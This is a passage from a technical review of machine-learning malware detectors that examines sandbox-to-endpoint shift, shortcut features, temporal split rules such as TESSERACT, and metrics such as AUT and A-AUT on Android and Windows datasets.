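Dambra and colleagues also conclude that dynamic features generalise better than static ones. With balanced training, this held for new families, where the dynamic detector caught 89.8% of malware and the static one 81.5%, but not for singletons, where the static detector caught 94.3% and the dynamic one 80.5%. Training on more families didn't always help the dynamic detector. It caught 95.8% of malware from new families after training on 370 families, but 89.8% after training on 670.

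None of these tests could show whether a detector had learned a shortcut from the goodware. All the benign files came through one software catalogue, Chocolatey, on one Windows 10 machine, and all the malware came from VirusTotal. The goodware is more varied than Group A's, with over 1,400 different signers, but a detector could still learn to recognise a Chocolatey installation. As with Open Malware, a high score on a malware-only test would not rule that out.

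## Detectors trained in a sandbox and used on real machines

A detector that uses behaviour traces can fail because of the program or the machine it runs on. Researchers usually train and test such detectors on traces from one sandbox, where each program typically runs for a minute or two. Many are then used on traces from endpoints, the computers that people and companies use every day.

On an endpoint, an antivirus product first checks a new program against lists of known files and signatures, and often runs a static model on it. If these checks are inconclusive and the user opens the program, the product records what the program does and the behavioural detector scores that trace. Running the program in a sandbox first would take too long.

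### Why the same program behaves differently

Malware that recognises a sandbox may hide its behaviour. Sandbox operators try to remove the signs that reveal a sandbox, but new ones appear. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) lists twelve traces of AI software, such as coding assistants' settings folders, that were present on computers set up for AI work but on none of seven sandboxes.

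Goodware also behaves differently from one environment to another, often because it needs user input. On real machines, the launcher for the Roblox game platform either downloads a long list of game files or starts a game, depending on what the user clicks. Kaya and colleagues found that in one sandbox it only wrote a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet access. In another, it downloaded the files but never started a game.

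Real machines also differ from each other. In *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (2021), Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues studied 7.6 million runs of about 26,000 programs on 5.4 million Windows computers. For each program, they counted the actions in every run, such as creating a file or changing a registry key, and calculated the interquartile range of the counts (the 75th percentile minus the 25th). The median range was 59 actions for malware and 8 for goodware.

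The Ramnit worm, for example, runs an exploit if it lacks administrator rights on a vulnerable version of Windows 7. The exploit creates many mutexes (named locks that programs use to coordinate). Ramnit skips the exploit on other machines, so a detector that looks for those mutexes would miss it there.

Running a malicious program on a few machines is enough to reveal most of the variation in its file names. Avllazagaj and colleagues found that names from one run of a program matched 82% of its runs on average, and names from three machines matched about 90%. Running a program on different machines also revealed more variation than running it again on different days.

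### The sandbox-to-endpoint experiment

Kaya and colleagues used these endpoint recordings to test detectors trained in a sandbox. After relabelling, they had about a million traces from 26,000 programs, of which only 900 were malicious. The traces came from customers of one antivirus company between January and July 2018.

They also needed sandbox traces from the same period. Rerunning the old programs would not have produced reliable traces, because malware often stops working once its operators' servers go offline. They collected stored reports from two commercial sandboxes through VirusTotal and discarded any made more than six months after a program first appeared. Programs first seen before April 2018 went into the training sets and later ones into the test sets.

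| Traces from | Malware, training | Goodware, training | Malware, test | Goodware, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox 1 (Tencent HABO) | 46,400 | 16,700 | 31,000 | 16,400 |
| Sandbox 2 (VirusTotal) | 34,500 | 7,800 | 18,100 | 7,300 |
| Endpoints | 500 | 16,500 | 400 | 8,100 |

The group kept only the kinds of action that all three sources record, such as creating files, processes and mutexes, and then trained three types of deep network based on published designs. The n-gram model counts pairs of neighbouring items in a trace, such as a folder and the file inside it. The hybrid model follows Neurlux, which combines convolution with attention. The third model is a transformer based on Nebula.

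Some endpoint programs had hundreds of traces. To weight programs equally, the group picked one trace at random from each program's first day and averaged the results over 100 draws. They set the threshold on each test set to give a 1% false positive rate, so a misplaced threshold can't explain the drop in detection.

The n-gram model trained in sandbox 1 caught about 95% of malware there, but only 17% on endpoints. The same design caught 49% on endpoints when trained on endpoint traces. The 78-point shift gap is therefore made up of 32 points of transfer loss and 46 points of difference in difficulty.

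The 95% comes from models whose settings were tuned for the sandbox, while the other two rounded figures come from models tuned for endpoints. The table uses only models tuned for endpoints, with sandbox 1 as the source. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Sandbox to sandbox | Sandbox to endpoint | Endpoint to endpoint | Shift gap | Transfer loss | Difficulty difference |
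|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram | 93.2 | 16.7 | 49.5 | 76.5 | 32.8 | 43.7 |
| Hybrid | 93.1 | 10.2 | 43.5 | 82.9 | 33.3 | 49.6 |
| Transformer | 87.8 | 8.3 | 42.8 | 79.5 | 34.5 | 45.0 |

The n-gram model, the simplest of the three, does best on endpoints by at least six points, whether the models are trained on sandbox or endpoint traces. When it is trained on sandbox traces, its AUC falls from 99.0% in the sandbox to 78.4% on endpoints. Training it on endpoint traces raises its endpoint AUC to 87.5%.

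A model does well on the sandbox test only if it was trained on similar traces. On the study's website, Kaya, Chen and colleagues report that the n-gram model trained on endpoints catches 9% of the malware in sandbox 1. Moving between sandboxes is also hard. The n-gram model trained in sandbox 1 caught between 61% and 70% of the malware in sandbox 2, depending on its settings.

### What the earlier defences leave behind

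Much of the difference in difficulty comes from how the endpoint programs were selected. The antivirus product recorded only programs that its earlier checks had not classified as benign or malicious, which excluded the easy cases. Malware too generic for antivirus products to assign to a family made up 23.8% of the malicious files in the endpoint test set, compared with 4.8% in the sandbox test set.

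Kaya and colleagues measured this effect by resampling the sandbox test set to match the mix of malware families on endpoints. The n-gram model's detection rate fell from 93.2% to 63.2%. By this estimate, ignoring the filter inflates the detection rate by 30 points, about two-thirds of the difference in difficulty.

The resampling left the goodware unchanged, although the filter makes goodware harder to classify too. Microsoft published 7.8% of the benign programs in the endpoint test set, and almost all of these were updates for Windows Defender, which change sensitive parts of the system. When these updates were the only goodware in the test, the endpoint-trained model's AUC was 62.6%.

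Disputed files, meaning those flagged by between 1 and 19 antivirus products, are also more common on endpoints. They made up 27.7% of the programs in the endpoint test set, compared with 15.9% in the sandbox set. Many researchers discard such files. Discarding them here would have raised the endpoint-trained model's detection rate from 49.5% to 66.9%.

Some of the remaining difficulty difference may come from a lack of training data, because the endpoint model was trained on only about 500 malicious programs. In a version of the experiment that used two traces per program, the detection rate rose from 35% with a quarter of the endpoint training data to 41% with half and 46% with all of it. Kaya and colleagues doubt that more data would bring endpoint detection up to the sandbox level. But the rate was still rising, so a vendor with far more data could probably do better than 49%. Part of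 the gap now counted as difficulty difference would then count as transfer loss.

*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector with a similar filter. It checks signatures first, then uses decision trees on EMBER's features, and passes a file to Nebula only if the trees are unsure. Signatures correctly classify about 13% of the test files and the trees decide about 80%. Passing more files to Nebula lowered the system's overall detection rate, and the group identifies this behavioural stage as the weakest. Nebula's input came from an emulator, software that imitates Windows, so this experiment does not test detection on real machines.

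The filter also means that the 17% covers only malware that the earlier stages missed, so an antivirus product as a whole would catch a larger share. If the earlier stages stopped 95% of malware, a behavioural stage that caught 17% of the rest would bring the total to about 95.9%, and one that caught 49% would bring it to about 97.5%.

### Shortcuts from the sandbox

The n-gram model's detection rate drops from 63.2% in the sandbox to 16.7% on endpoints, even with the same mix of malware families. One likely reason is that sandbox traces contain shortcuts. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 features that were common in one sandbox's malware and absent from its goodware, but did not carry over to other environments. The table shows four of them and the share of programs whose traces contain each.

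| Name in the trace | Sandbox 1 | Sandbox 2 | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SogouExplorer, a web browser | 9.0%, all malware | 0.0% | 0.2%, all goodware |
| PersonalBankPortal, a banking program | 3.3%, all malware | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Spotify | 0.1%, all goodware | 3.0%, all malware | 0.2%, all goodware |
| Python | 0.0% | 3.1%, all malware | 0.1%, all goodware |

The sandbox operators had probably installed these programs to make their machines look realistic or to attract malware. Some malware spreads by attaching itself to other programs, so its traces contain the names of whatever is installed. Banking trojans inject code into the banking program. In both cases the behaviour is malicious, but the name of the target depends on what is installed in the sandbox.

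Kaya and colleagues write on the website that most of the features their sandbox models rely on are missing from endpoint traces, but they give no number. The table shows that shortcuts were available, but not how much each one affected the models' scores. Retraining the models without the shortcuts would have tested their effect more directly.

Trace length is another shortcut. When malware detects a sandbox and stops running, it leaves a short trace, so a model trained on sandbox traces learns to treat short traces as suspicious. On endpoints, very short traces are no more likely than longer ones to come from malware. Traces with fewer than ten actions make up about a fifth of all endpoint traces. The model caught 15% of the malware in this group, compared with 20% overall.

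Sandbox traces also vary too little. The group measured the distance between traces by how much better they compress together than separately. The distance is near 0 for almost identical traces and near 1 for traces with little in common. For programs from the browser maker Opera, the average distance was 0.05 within sandbox 1, but 0.69 between endpoint traces and 0.70 between sandbox 1 and endpoints. Adding traces from the second sandbox to the training data barely helped, and endpoint detection reached at most 17.5%.

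### Attempts to improve endpoint detection

Kaya and colleagues first tried using a drift detector to reject unfamiliar traces. They set it to reject 15% of traces from the training sandbox, and it rejected 68% of the endpoint malware and 46% of the endpoint goodware. The model still caught only 25.6% of the remaining malware.

Two of the three changes then made to the training were resampling and soft labels. Resampling changes the mix of malware families in the sandbox training set. Soft labels replace the yes/no label for disputed endpoint files with a number between 0 and 1. If d antivirus products flag a file, its label is (d/20)^0.75, capped at 1, so a file with five detections gets about 0.35. Soft labels make the model less confident about labels that may be wrong.

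Invariant learning trains the network to represent two traces of the same program in a similar way. The training loss becomes

L = L₀ − α · average of cos(z₁, z₂)

where L₀ is the usual classification loss and z₁ and z₂ are the network's internal representations of the two traces. The cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction, and α controls how strongly training favours this. A sandbox model learns from pairs of traces from the two sandboxes, about 15,000 in all, and an endpoint model from pairs of traces from different real machines. A feature like SogouExplorer, which appears in only one sandbox, makes the two representations differ, so the extra term discourages the network from using it.

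The table shows results for the n-gram model.

| Training traces | Change to the training | Endpoint malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox 1 | none | 16.7% |
| Sandbox 1 | equal numbers from every family | 15.9% |
| Sandbox 1 | family mix of the endpoint training set | 20.0% |
| Sandbox 1 | endpoint family mix and invariant learning | 21.6% |
| Endpoints | none | 49.5% |
| Endpoints | soft labels | 50.6% |
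| Endpoints | soft labels and invariant learning | 51.8% |

Soft labels helped the hybrid model more, raising its detection rate from 43.5% to 49.2%. Invariant learning also made scores more consistent between machines. For the endpoint model, the average standard deviation of a benign program's scores fell from 5.6 points to 0.8, though it stayed about the same for malware.

The smaller gains may be partly luck. With about 400 malicious test programs, a 50% detection rate has a standard error of 2.5 points. Comparing models on the same programs is more precise, but the group also used the endpoint test set to choose the models' settings, including α.

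The shift gap overstates the improvement on endpoints. On the leaderboard that Kaya and colleagues maintain, resampling and invariant learning together lowered the sandbox model's score in sandbox 1 from 93.2% to 69.0%. This drop accounts for most of the 29-point reduction in the model's gap, from 76.5 to 47.4, and only 5 of those points came from better detection on endpoints.

An easier way to improve a model is to choose its settings using a different sandbox from the one it was trained in. For the n-gram model trained in sandbox 1, this raised endpoint detection from 11.2% to 13.9%. The group also ranked more than 100 models of each type by their scores in each environment. The rank correlation between scores in the training sandbox and on endpoints ranged from −0.46 to 0.84, depending on the model type and sandbox. Between scores in the other sandbox and on endpoints, it ranged from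 0.31 to 0.75. Scores in the training sandbox are therefore an unreliable guide to endpoint performance, and models that score better there sometimes do worse on endpoints.

When only a few endpoint traces are available, retraining just the last layer of a sandbox-trained model on them beats training from scratch by about 3 to 5 points. Training from scratch worked better with more than about 30% of the study's endpoint data.

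### One company's data from 2018

The endpoint traces cover half a year and come from one company's customers, who may be more careful than other users. Another vendor's earlier checks would let through different programs, which could change both parts of the gap. The traces contain no network activity. Kaya and colleagues did not know how either sandbox was configured, so they could not test whether a more realistic sandbox would produce better training data. Their detectors wait until a program has finished running, so catching malware before it does damage would be harder.

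Nobody appears to have repeated the endpoint test on another company's data. The group can't share the endpoint traces, but it offers to run other researchers' detectors on them. In January 2026 the leaderboard listed only six entries, all from the group itself.

Later work has mostly continued to use sandbox data. *Malware Detection based on API Calls* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment on the same dataset with a random split, so it does not test how a detector performs on a different machine. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) retrained Neurlux on sandbox reports and tested it on reports for programs from the following year. Neurlux caught 92.5% of malware with about 1% false alarms, close to the hybrid model's sandbox result.

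Saul and colleagues also had a language model write detection rules from sandbox reports. They suggest that the model would avoid shortcuts such as Spotify because it can identify Spotify as a music service. The malware these rules missed usually had very short reports, sometimes because the program had crashed. An endpoint test would show whether the rules avoid sandbox shortcuts, but all the reports in this study came from sandboxes.

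## How the choice of dates and splits sets the measured gap

A deployed detector must classify files that appeared after its training data. Many researchers instead hold out a random share of one collection for testing, so the training and test files come from the same months. Even when they split by date, the measured gap depends on which date they assign to each file and which year they train on.

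### Why a random split hides decay

If a family of 100 malicious apps first appeared in 2016, a detector in ten-fold cross-validation would train on about 90 of them and then classify the rest. A detector trained at the end of 2015 would have had none of them to train on. The random split also trains the detector on goodware that did not exist at the end of 2015, such as apps that use Android functions released in 2016.

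A random split can put near-copies of test files in the training set. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) measured this on the MOTIF dataset and trained an image-recognition network to name each file's malware family. With training files from January 2020 or earlier and test files from the following months, 2.3% of the test files had a near-copy in the training set, and accuracy was 20.6%. With random splits of the same size, about 18% had a near-copy, and accuracy was 45.4%.

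The extra near-copies could directly explain at most about 16 of those 25 points, and only if the network classified them all correctly and would otherwise have misclassified them all. The rest probably comes from looser resemblances within families and from changes in the later malware. *AndroTruth* (2025) reports that scores also fall when the later apps all belong to families in the training set, so new families are not the only cause. An early cut-off date can also lower scores by leaving fewer apps to train on.

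### Three rules for a realistic test

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, proposed three rules for testing detectors over time. They divide the test period into slots, usually of one month, and require that:

- every training file is older than every test file
- the goodware and malware in each slot come from the same period
- the share of malware in the test files is close to its share in real use

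The original test of DREBIN broke the rule on training dates because Arp and colleagues split their apps at random. The original test of MaMaDroid, a detector that models which functions tend to call which, broke the rule on matching periods because its goodware and malware came from different times. If all the malicious apps in a dataset are older than a certain Android function, any app in the dataset that uses the function must be benign, so a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones.

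MaMaDroid's best published result, an F1 of 0.99, also broke the rule on the share of malware, because 86% of the apps in the test were malicious. Flagging every app in that test as malware would give an F1 of 0.92. Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates that 6% to 19% of Android apps are malicious, and settled on 10%.

The share of malware has a large effect on F1 in newer data too. Chow and colleagues used Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023 to build two kinds of sample, each with 19,645 malicious apps but different amounts of goodware. DeepDREBIN's F1, averaged over time, was 0.61 when malware made up 42% of the sample and 0.44 when it made up 10%.

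Researchers have less evidence about the right share of malware in a test set for Windows. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) follows the two rules on dates, but half of its test files are malicious. Its test plan therefore includes a second analysis with less malware, down to about one malicious file for every 55 benign ones, which may be closer to the mix on company computers.

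### Scores under biased and corrected splits

Pendlebury and colleagues tested the rules on 129,728 apps from AndroZoo. They trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) published an extended version, also called *TESSERACT*, with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and a four-year test period. They kept only the 10,000 most useful DREBIN features, partly because DeepDREBIN would have been too slow to train on all two million.

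The table shows F1 with 10% malware in both training and testing.

| Split | DREBIN, 2014–2016 | MaMaDroid, 2014–2016 | DREBIN, 2014–2018 | DeepDREBIN, 2014–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Some test apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Goodware and malware from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| All three rules followed | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

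DeepDREBIN's F1 falls from 0.84 in cross-validation to 0.36 when the split follows the rules. The linear DREBIN model has a similar cross-validation F1, 0.85, but its F1 falls less under the same rules.

Taking goodware and malware from different periods can raise or lower a detector's score. It raised DREBIN's F1 by 0.19 on the smaller dataset but lowered it by 0.17 on the larger one. A detector that has learned to recognise an app's age can do very well or very badly, depending on how age and label are related in the test files.

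An unrealistically high share of malware can hide the decay completely. Pendlebury and colleagues trained DREBIN and MaMaDroid on older apps and tested them on newer ones, with 90% malware in both sets. DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, close to the 0.95 that flagging every app as malware would have scored.

### Area Under Time

Pendlebury and colleagues also proposed a way to summarise a detector's scores over the test period. If f(xₖ) is the score in slot k and there are N slots, the Area Under Time is

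AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ [f(xₖ) + f(xₖ₊₁)] / 2

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. Each term is the average of two neighbouring slots. If a detector's monthly F1 is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the three pairs average 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the AUT is their mean, 0.70. The measure works with any score between 0 and 1, and a perfect detector has an AUT of 1.

A detector that scored 0.7 every month would have the same AUT as one that started at 0.5 and rose to 0.9. A company that retrains every two months would care only about the first two scores. In Kan and colleagues' tests, DREBIN's AUT was 0.50 over 48 months, but 0.75 over the first three and 0.14 over the last three.

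AUT also weights every month equally, however many files that month has. The dataset that Kan and colleagues used has only 75 apps for December 2016, compared with about 5,500 for each month of 2017.

An AUT based on F1 can also stay almost constant while the mix of missed malware and false alarms changes. Kan and colleagues tuned the share of malware in DREBIN's training set, which the rules do not fix, using the last four months of the training year. Raising that share from about 10% to 55% changed the AUT from 0.50 to 0.51. Missed malware fell from 13,251 apps to 10,409, but false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053.

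### Does the deep model age better?

On the smaller dataset, the deep network that uses DREBIN's features had the highest two-year AUT (0.64), followed by the linear model (0.58) and MaMaDroid (0.32). Pendlebury and colleagues suggested that the network's learned representation might stay useful for longer, while a linear model may depend too heavily on a few features that soon become obsolete. They did not claim that this would be true of deep learning in general.

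Kan and colleagues' longer test gave a different result. The table shows the AUT of F1 for the two models after training on 2014.

| Test period | DREBIN | DeepDREBIN |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| All 48 months | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The deep model performs better only in the second year. Kan and colleagues concluded that its earlier advantage is not consistent, but did not establish why it performs better in some periods.

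DeepDREBIN's AUT of 0.49 is much higher than its F1 of 0.36 in the table of splits. Averaging by month explains only part of this difference, because the error counts that Kan and colleagues give alongside the AUT imply an F1 of about 0.44 for the whole period. The 0.49 and the 0.36 therefore probably come from different training runs. If so, chance in training changes the score by more than the 0.01 difference between the two models' AUTs.

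Retraining every month on all the apps seen so far raised the AUT to 0.79 for DREBIN and 0.82 for DeepDREBIN. The later apps are therefore not much harder for a detector with recent training data, and most of the decay is transfer loss. The retrained detectors also had more training data, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

### Windows programs and PDF files

Kan and colleagues repeated the test on two other kinds of file. For Windows, they trained boosted decision trees on EMBER features from the first three months of 2017 and got an AUT of 0.80 on the next 21 months. For PDF documents, they used 1.6 million files from 14 weeks of 2012, trained a random forest on the first four weeks, and got an AUT of 0.97 on the other ten.

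Kan and colleagues concluded that Windows and PDF malware drifts much less than Android malware. That may be true, but their comparison is weak evidence for it. Ten weeks is too short to show much decay, as they acknowledge. About 37% of the labelled EMBER files are malicious, compared with 10% in the Android tests, and the higher share raises F1. EMBER's strict labelling rule also makes it a relatively easy test.

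The decay in the Windows test is also hard to interpret. F1 dropped after January 2018 and then levelled off. Malware that was harder to classify had been deliberately chosen for the 2018 edition of EMBER, so the drop may reflect that choice more than how malware changed that year.

### Two datasets that follow the same rules

Scores from different datasets may not be comparable even when the datasets follow the rules. APIGraph and Transcendent (the same 259,230 apps that Kan and colleagues used) both follow them and cover 2014 to 2018, yet all five of Chow and colleagues' detectors did better on APIGraph, often by a wide margin.

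In the revised version of their paper, *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow and colleagues looked for a cause that did not depend on any detector by measuring family overlap, the share of malicious test apps whose family also appears in the training data. With 2014 apps as the training data, overlap fell steadily in the Transcendent dataset as new families replaced old ones, but it had no clear trend in the APIGraph dataset. The datasets contained different malware from the same years because of some difference in how researchers had collected the apps.

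The datasets differed in their app markets, kinds of date and antivirus thresholds. Chow and colleagues tested the effect of the app markets separately.

### Which date belongs to an app

An Android app can have several dates:

- The creation date is when someone last modified the app's code file, classes.dex.
- The publication date is when the app went up on a market such as Google Play.
- Third-party dates record when an outside service, such as AndroZoo or VirusTotal, first received the app.

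Transcendent uses apps' creation dates, while APIGraph uses the dates they were first submitted to VirusTotal. The choice affects which apps enter a dataset as well as their order, because researchers also use the dates to select apps from the period they are studying.

Creation dates are useful for tracing how malware develops, but attackers can easily change them, and Android's development tools have removed them by default since 2016. Old malware also keeps circulating. If someone republishes a 2014 trojan in 2018, a test based on creation dates still places it in 2014, although people who download apps in 2018 may encounter it. Leaving such apps out of the later months probably makes the detector's performance seem to decay faster than it would on a real app market, since a detector trained on apps from 2014 should recognise many of them.

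Pendlebury and colleagues defended using creation dates, noting that AndroZoo's maintainers recommended them and that, in a check of 25,000 apps, these dates always matched VirusTotal's first-seen dates within the study period. The check compared only these two dates, so it could not show whether either matched the app's release date on a market.

Chow and colleagues compared VirusTotal and AndroZoo dates with publication dates for about 430,000 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2023. Their similarity score is 1 if two kinds of date put the same apps in the same months and near 0 if they almost never agree. For malware, VirusTotal dates scored between 0.14 and 0.23, and AndroZoo dates scored between 0.58 and 0.71. AndroZoo dates were less reliable for goodware, scoring only 0.24 in 2022.

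If apps reached VirusTotal after a constant delay, shifting all the dates back would correct for it. Chow and colleagues therefore used a method that stretches and shifts one series of dates to fit the other. Even then, VirusTotal's dates for malware from 2023 fitted no better than random dates after publication. AndroZoo's dates fitted better than random ones in every year, but by only 10% for malware from 2023.

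The group concluded that researchers who want to study a market must use that market's own publication dates. Their argument is strong for Google Play, but Windows has no central market to supply such dates. VirusTotal's first submission date is often the best estimate for Windows files, so some files in any monthly Windows test may be much older than their recorded dates.

Chow and colleagues' closest evidence on how the kind of date affects decay comes from their attempt to recreate APIGraph with new malware. They do not plot decay curves for the same apps under each kind of date. They couldn't get VirusTotal dates for all the new malware, so they used creation dates, and they also lowered the antivirus threshold from 15 detections to 4. HCC's AUT barely changed, from 0.84 to an average of 0.83 over three samples. Over the last 18 months it fell from 0.84 to 0.79, so the decay became a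 little steeper. Because the dates and the threshold changed together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

### The year in which someone samples the archive

Two groups that use the same sampling method can get different datasets if they sample in different years. Chow and colleagues recreated the Transcendent dataset three times from the apps that AndroZoo held when the original was collected, in 2017 and 2019. They then did the same with everything AndroZoo held in May 2025. Both sets of recreations used creation dates, the same threshold and the same number of malicious apps per month.

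The samples drawn in 2025 had a higher family overlap for apps dated 2017 and 2018, and varied less from one another. AndroZoo had added many more apps with old creation dates between the two rounds of sampling. Chow and colleagues take this as a sign that old malware had reappeared, but some of the apps may have been on a market all along before AndroZoo's crawler found them. Either way, the 2025 samples contain more malware from families in the 2014 training data, so they should be an easier test.

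### Lucky splits

Researchers usually train on the first year of a dataset and test on the rest. Chow and colleagues trained on each year from 2014 to 2017 in turn and tested on the next year. The table shows the AUT of F1 for three detectors on Transcendent.

| Trained on, tested on | DREBIN | DeepDREBIN | MalScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, 2015 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| 2015, 2016 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
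| 2016, 2017 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 2017, 2018 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

All four splits follow all three rules, but a paper that reported only the last split would rank MalScan first and DREBIN last. In the other three years, DREBIN is first, and MalScan is far behind in two of them.

DREBIN and DeepDREBIN perform worst when trained on apps from 2016. The Transcendent dataset has few apps from the end of that year, so the detectors may have had little recent data to learn from. The 2017 apps may also have been unusually hard to classify.

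The detectors in Kan and colleagues' test did badly on 2018 data because their training data was four years old, rather than because 2018 was a hard year. DREBIN scored 0.39 on 2018 data in that test, after training on 2014 data, but 0.80 when trained on 2017 data. The scores for DeepDREBIN were 0.37 and 0.82. The two studies may have prepared the features differently, but that is unlikely to explain differences of more than 0.4.

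To reduce the influence of any one year, Chow and colleagues proposed the average AUT (A-AUT), the mean of the AUTs from successive splits, reported with their standard deviation. For DREBIN on Transcendent, the AUTs are 0.71, 0.75, 0.63 and 0.80, which give a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.06.

| Detector | A-AUT, APIGraph | A-AUT, Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.88 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |
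| DeepDREBIN | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.10 |
| HCC | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |

Chow and colleagues conclude from the Transcendent figures that DREBIN is slightly better than DeepDREBIN and more stable. The evidence for the difference in means is weak, because there are only four splits and almost all of the difference comes from the 2016 training year. On APIGraph the order is reversed. Changing the dataset changes each detector's A-AUT by between 0.16 and 0.20, while switching between these three detectors changes it by at most 0.03.

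The standard deviation reflects both a detector's stability and the difficulty of the test years, because some years are harder for every detector. Comparing two detectors year by year, as in the table of splits, removes much of the variation caused by difficulty. Chow and colleagues recommend publishing the yearly figures whenever the averages are close.

A-AUT with one-year windows measures a detector's average performance in the year after training, so it gives no information about the third or fourth year. On the same Transcendent apps, DREBIN has an A-AUT of 0.72 and a 48-month AUT of 0.50. Both figures are correct, but they apply to companies with different retraining schedules.

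### How the antivirus threshold changes the sample

A high threshold removes many of the malicious apps that are hard for antivirus products to recognise, and these may be hard for a learned detector too.

Chow and colleagues sampled new malware for both datasets at thresholds of 2, 4 and 15 detections, three times per threshold, and tested HCC on the samples. The table shows HCC's AUT. Each dataset's original threshold has only one result, which comes from the original apps.

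| Malware threshold | APIGraph, all test months | APIGraph, last 18 months | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 detections | 0.84 (original) | 0.84 (original) | 0.50 ± 0.03 |
| 4 detections | 0.83 ± 0.01 | 0.79 ± 0.03 | 0.46 (original) |
| 2 detections | 0.77 ± 0.03 | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.45 ± 0.02 |

On APIGraph, the strict threshold of 15 detections hides much of the late decay. Reducing it to 2 lowers HCC's score by 0.07 over the whole test period, but by 0.16 over the last 18 months. On Transcendent the effect is small, and Chow and colleagues did not find it statistically significant.

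They recommend a threshold of two detections because it keeps more of the malware in circulation. But files with only two or three detections are also more likely to be harmless files that antivirus products flagged by mistake. Some of the drop on APIGraph may therefore come from wrong labels, and manually checking a few hundred such apps would help to show how much.

The threshold explains little of the difference between the datasets. When both use a threshold of 4 detections and creation dates, HCC still scores 0.83 on APIGraph and 0.46 on Transcendent. The app markets are therefore the most likely main cause. APIGraph's malware and goodware have different origins, which a detector can use to tell them apart in every test month, even as the malware changes. A decay curve can therefore be flat because the detector has learned where the apps came from.

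## How far detectors decay and what changes in the files

In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained Android detectors on apps from 2013 and tested them on apps from as late as 2025. A network with static features had an F1 of 90.6% on the earliest test apps, 43.1% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 28.2% on apps from 2018 to 2025. Its AUC fell from 97.4% to 77.3% and then rose to 81.2%, so the second drop in F1 doesn't mean the network got worse at ranking malware above goodware.

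### Twelve years of Android apps

McNdroid contains 858,859 apps from AndroZoo. It leaves out 2015, for which the archive has too few valid apps. Kamol and colleagues labelled an app malicious if at least four antivirus products flagged it and benign if none did, and discarded the rest. They extracted three kinds of input from every app:

- Static features follow DREBIN. The group drew up the list from 2013 training apps only and kept the 2,390 features that vary enough to be useful.
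- Dynamic features are 17,483 numbers from VirusTotal's sandbox reports.
- Graph features are 2,793 numbers that describe the app's function call graph, including which sensitive functions it uses.

The table shows three of the six models: a multilayer network, a transformer and LightGBM's boosted trees. All figures are percentages.

| Model and input | F1, 2014 | F1, 2016–17 | F1, 2018–25 | AUC, 2014 | AUC, 2016–17 | AUC, 2018–25 |
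|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, static | 90.6 | 43.1 | 28.2 | 97.4 | 77.3 | 81.2 |
| Network, dynamic | 82.9 | 38.7 | 32.2 | 92.0 | 69.9 | 63.7 |
| Network, graph | 82.1 | 36.9 | 15.4 | 93.3 | 65.2 | 53.3 |
| Network, combined | 90.7 | 42.7 | 29.0 | 98.3 | 77.9 | 79.4 |
| Transformer, static | 88.5 | 39.5 | 28.9 | 97.7 | 68.4 | 82.4 |
| Transformer, dynamic | 80.4 | 39.2 | 29.4 | 91.1 | 68.4 | 60.4 |
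| Transformer, graph | 41.8 | 29.4 | 18.3 | 66.9 | 67.5 | 35.8 |
| Transformer, combined | 91.0 | 44.8 | 43.4 | 97.9 | 80.8 | 69.2 |
| LightGBM, static | 91.6 | 40.3 | 35.7 | 98.4 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
| LightGBM, dynamic | 85.2 | 34.7 | 25.3 | 94.0 | 74.5 | 65.1 |
| LightGBM, graph | 91.5 | 32.6 | 29.8 | 98.1 | 81.5 | 76.4 |
| LightGBM, combined | 92.6 | 39.7 | 47.9 | 98.7 | 78.9 | 79.1 |

The transformer had already failed on graph features in the first test, so its later scores are weak evidence about ageing. DetectBERT, another transformer in the study, had an F1 of zero and an AUC of 50% on the same features. LightGBM scored 91.5% with them, so the features contained enough information for detection.

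With static features, LightGBM has the highest AUC of the three models in every period. The deep models show no sign of ageing better.

The averages hide large differences between years. For the static network in 2016–17, the published F1 is 43.1 ± 30.2. The paper gives the spreads for combined inputs twice, and in the first two periods one version is about √2 times the other, which is the ratio between the sample and population standard deviations of two values. Each average therefore probably covers two yearly scores. If so, the static network's F1 would be about 73% in one year and 13% in the other, and its AUC about 91% and 64%.

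By the same reasoning, the 2014 column probably also includes held-out apps from 2013. The static network's F1 would then be about 97% on one year and 84% on the other, and the loss after one year would be larger than the table shows.

### Thresholds and the share of malware

Flagging every app as malware would have given an average F1 of about 53% in 2016–17, higher than any F1 score in the table for that period. A detector can score below that only if it misses malware. Most of the AUCs are well above 50%, so a lower threshold would probably have recovered part of the lost F1, but it could not have recovered all of it because AUC fell too.

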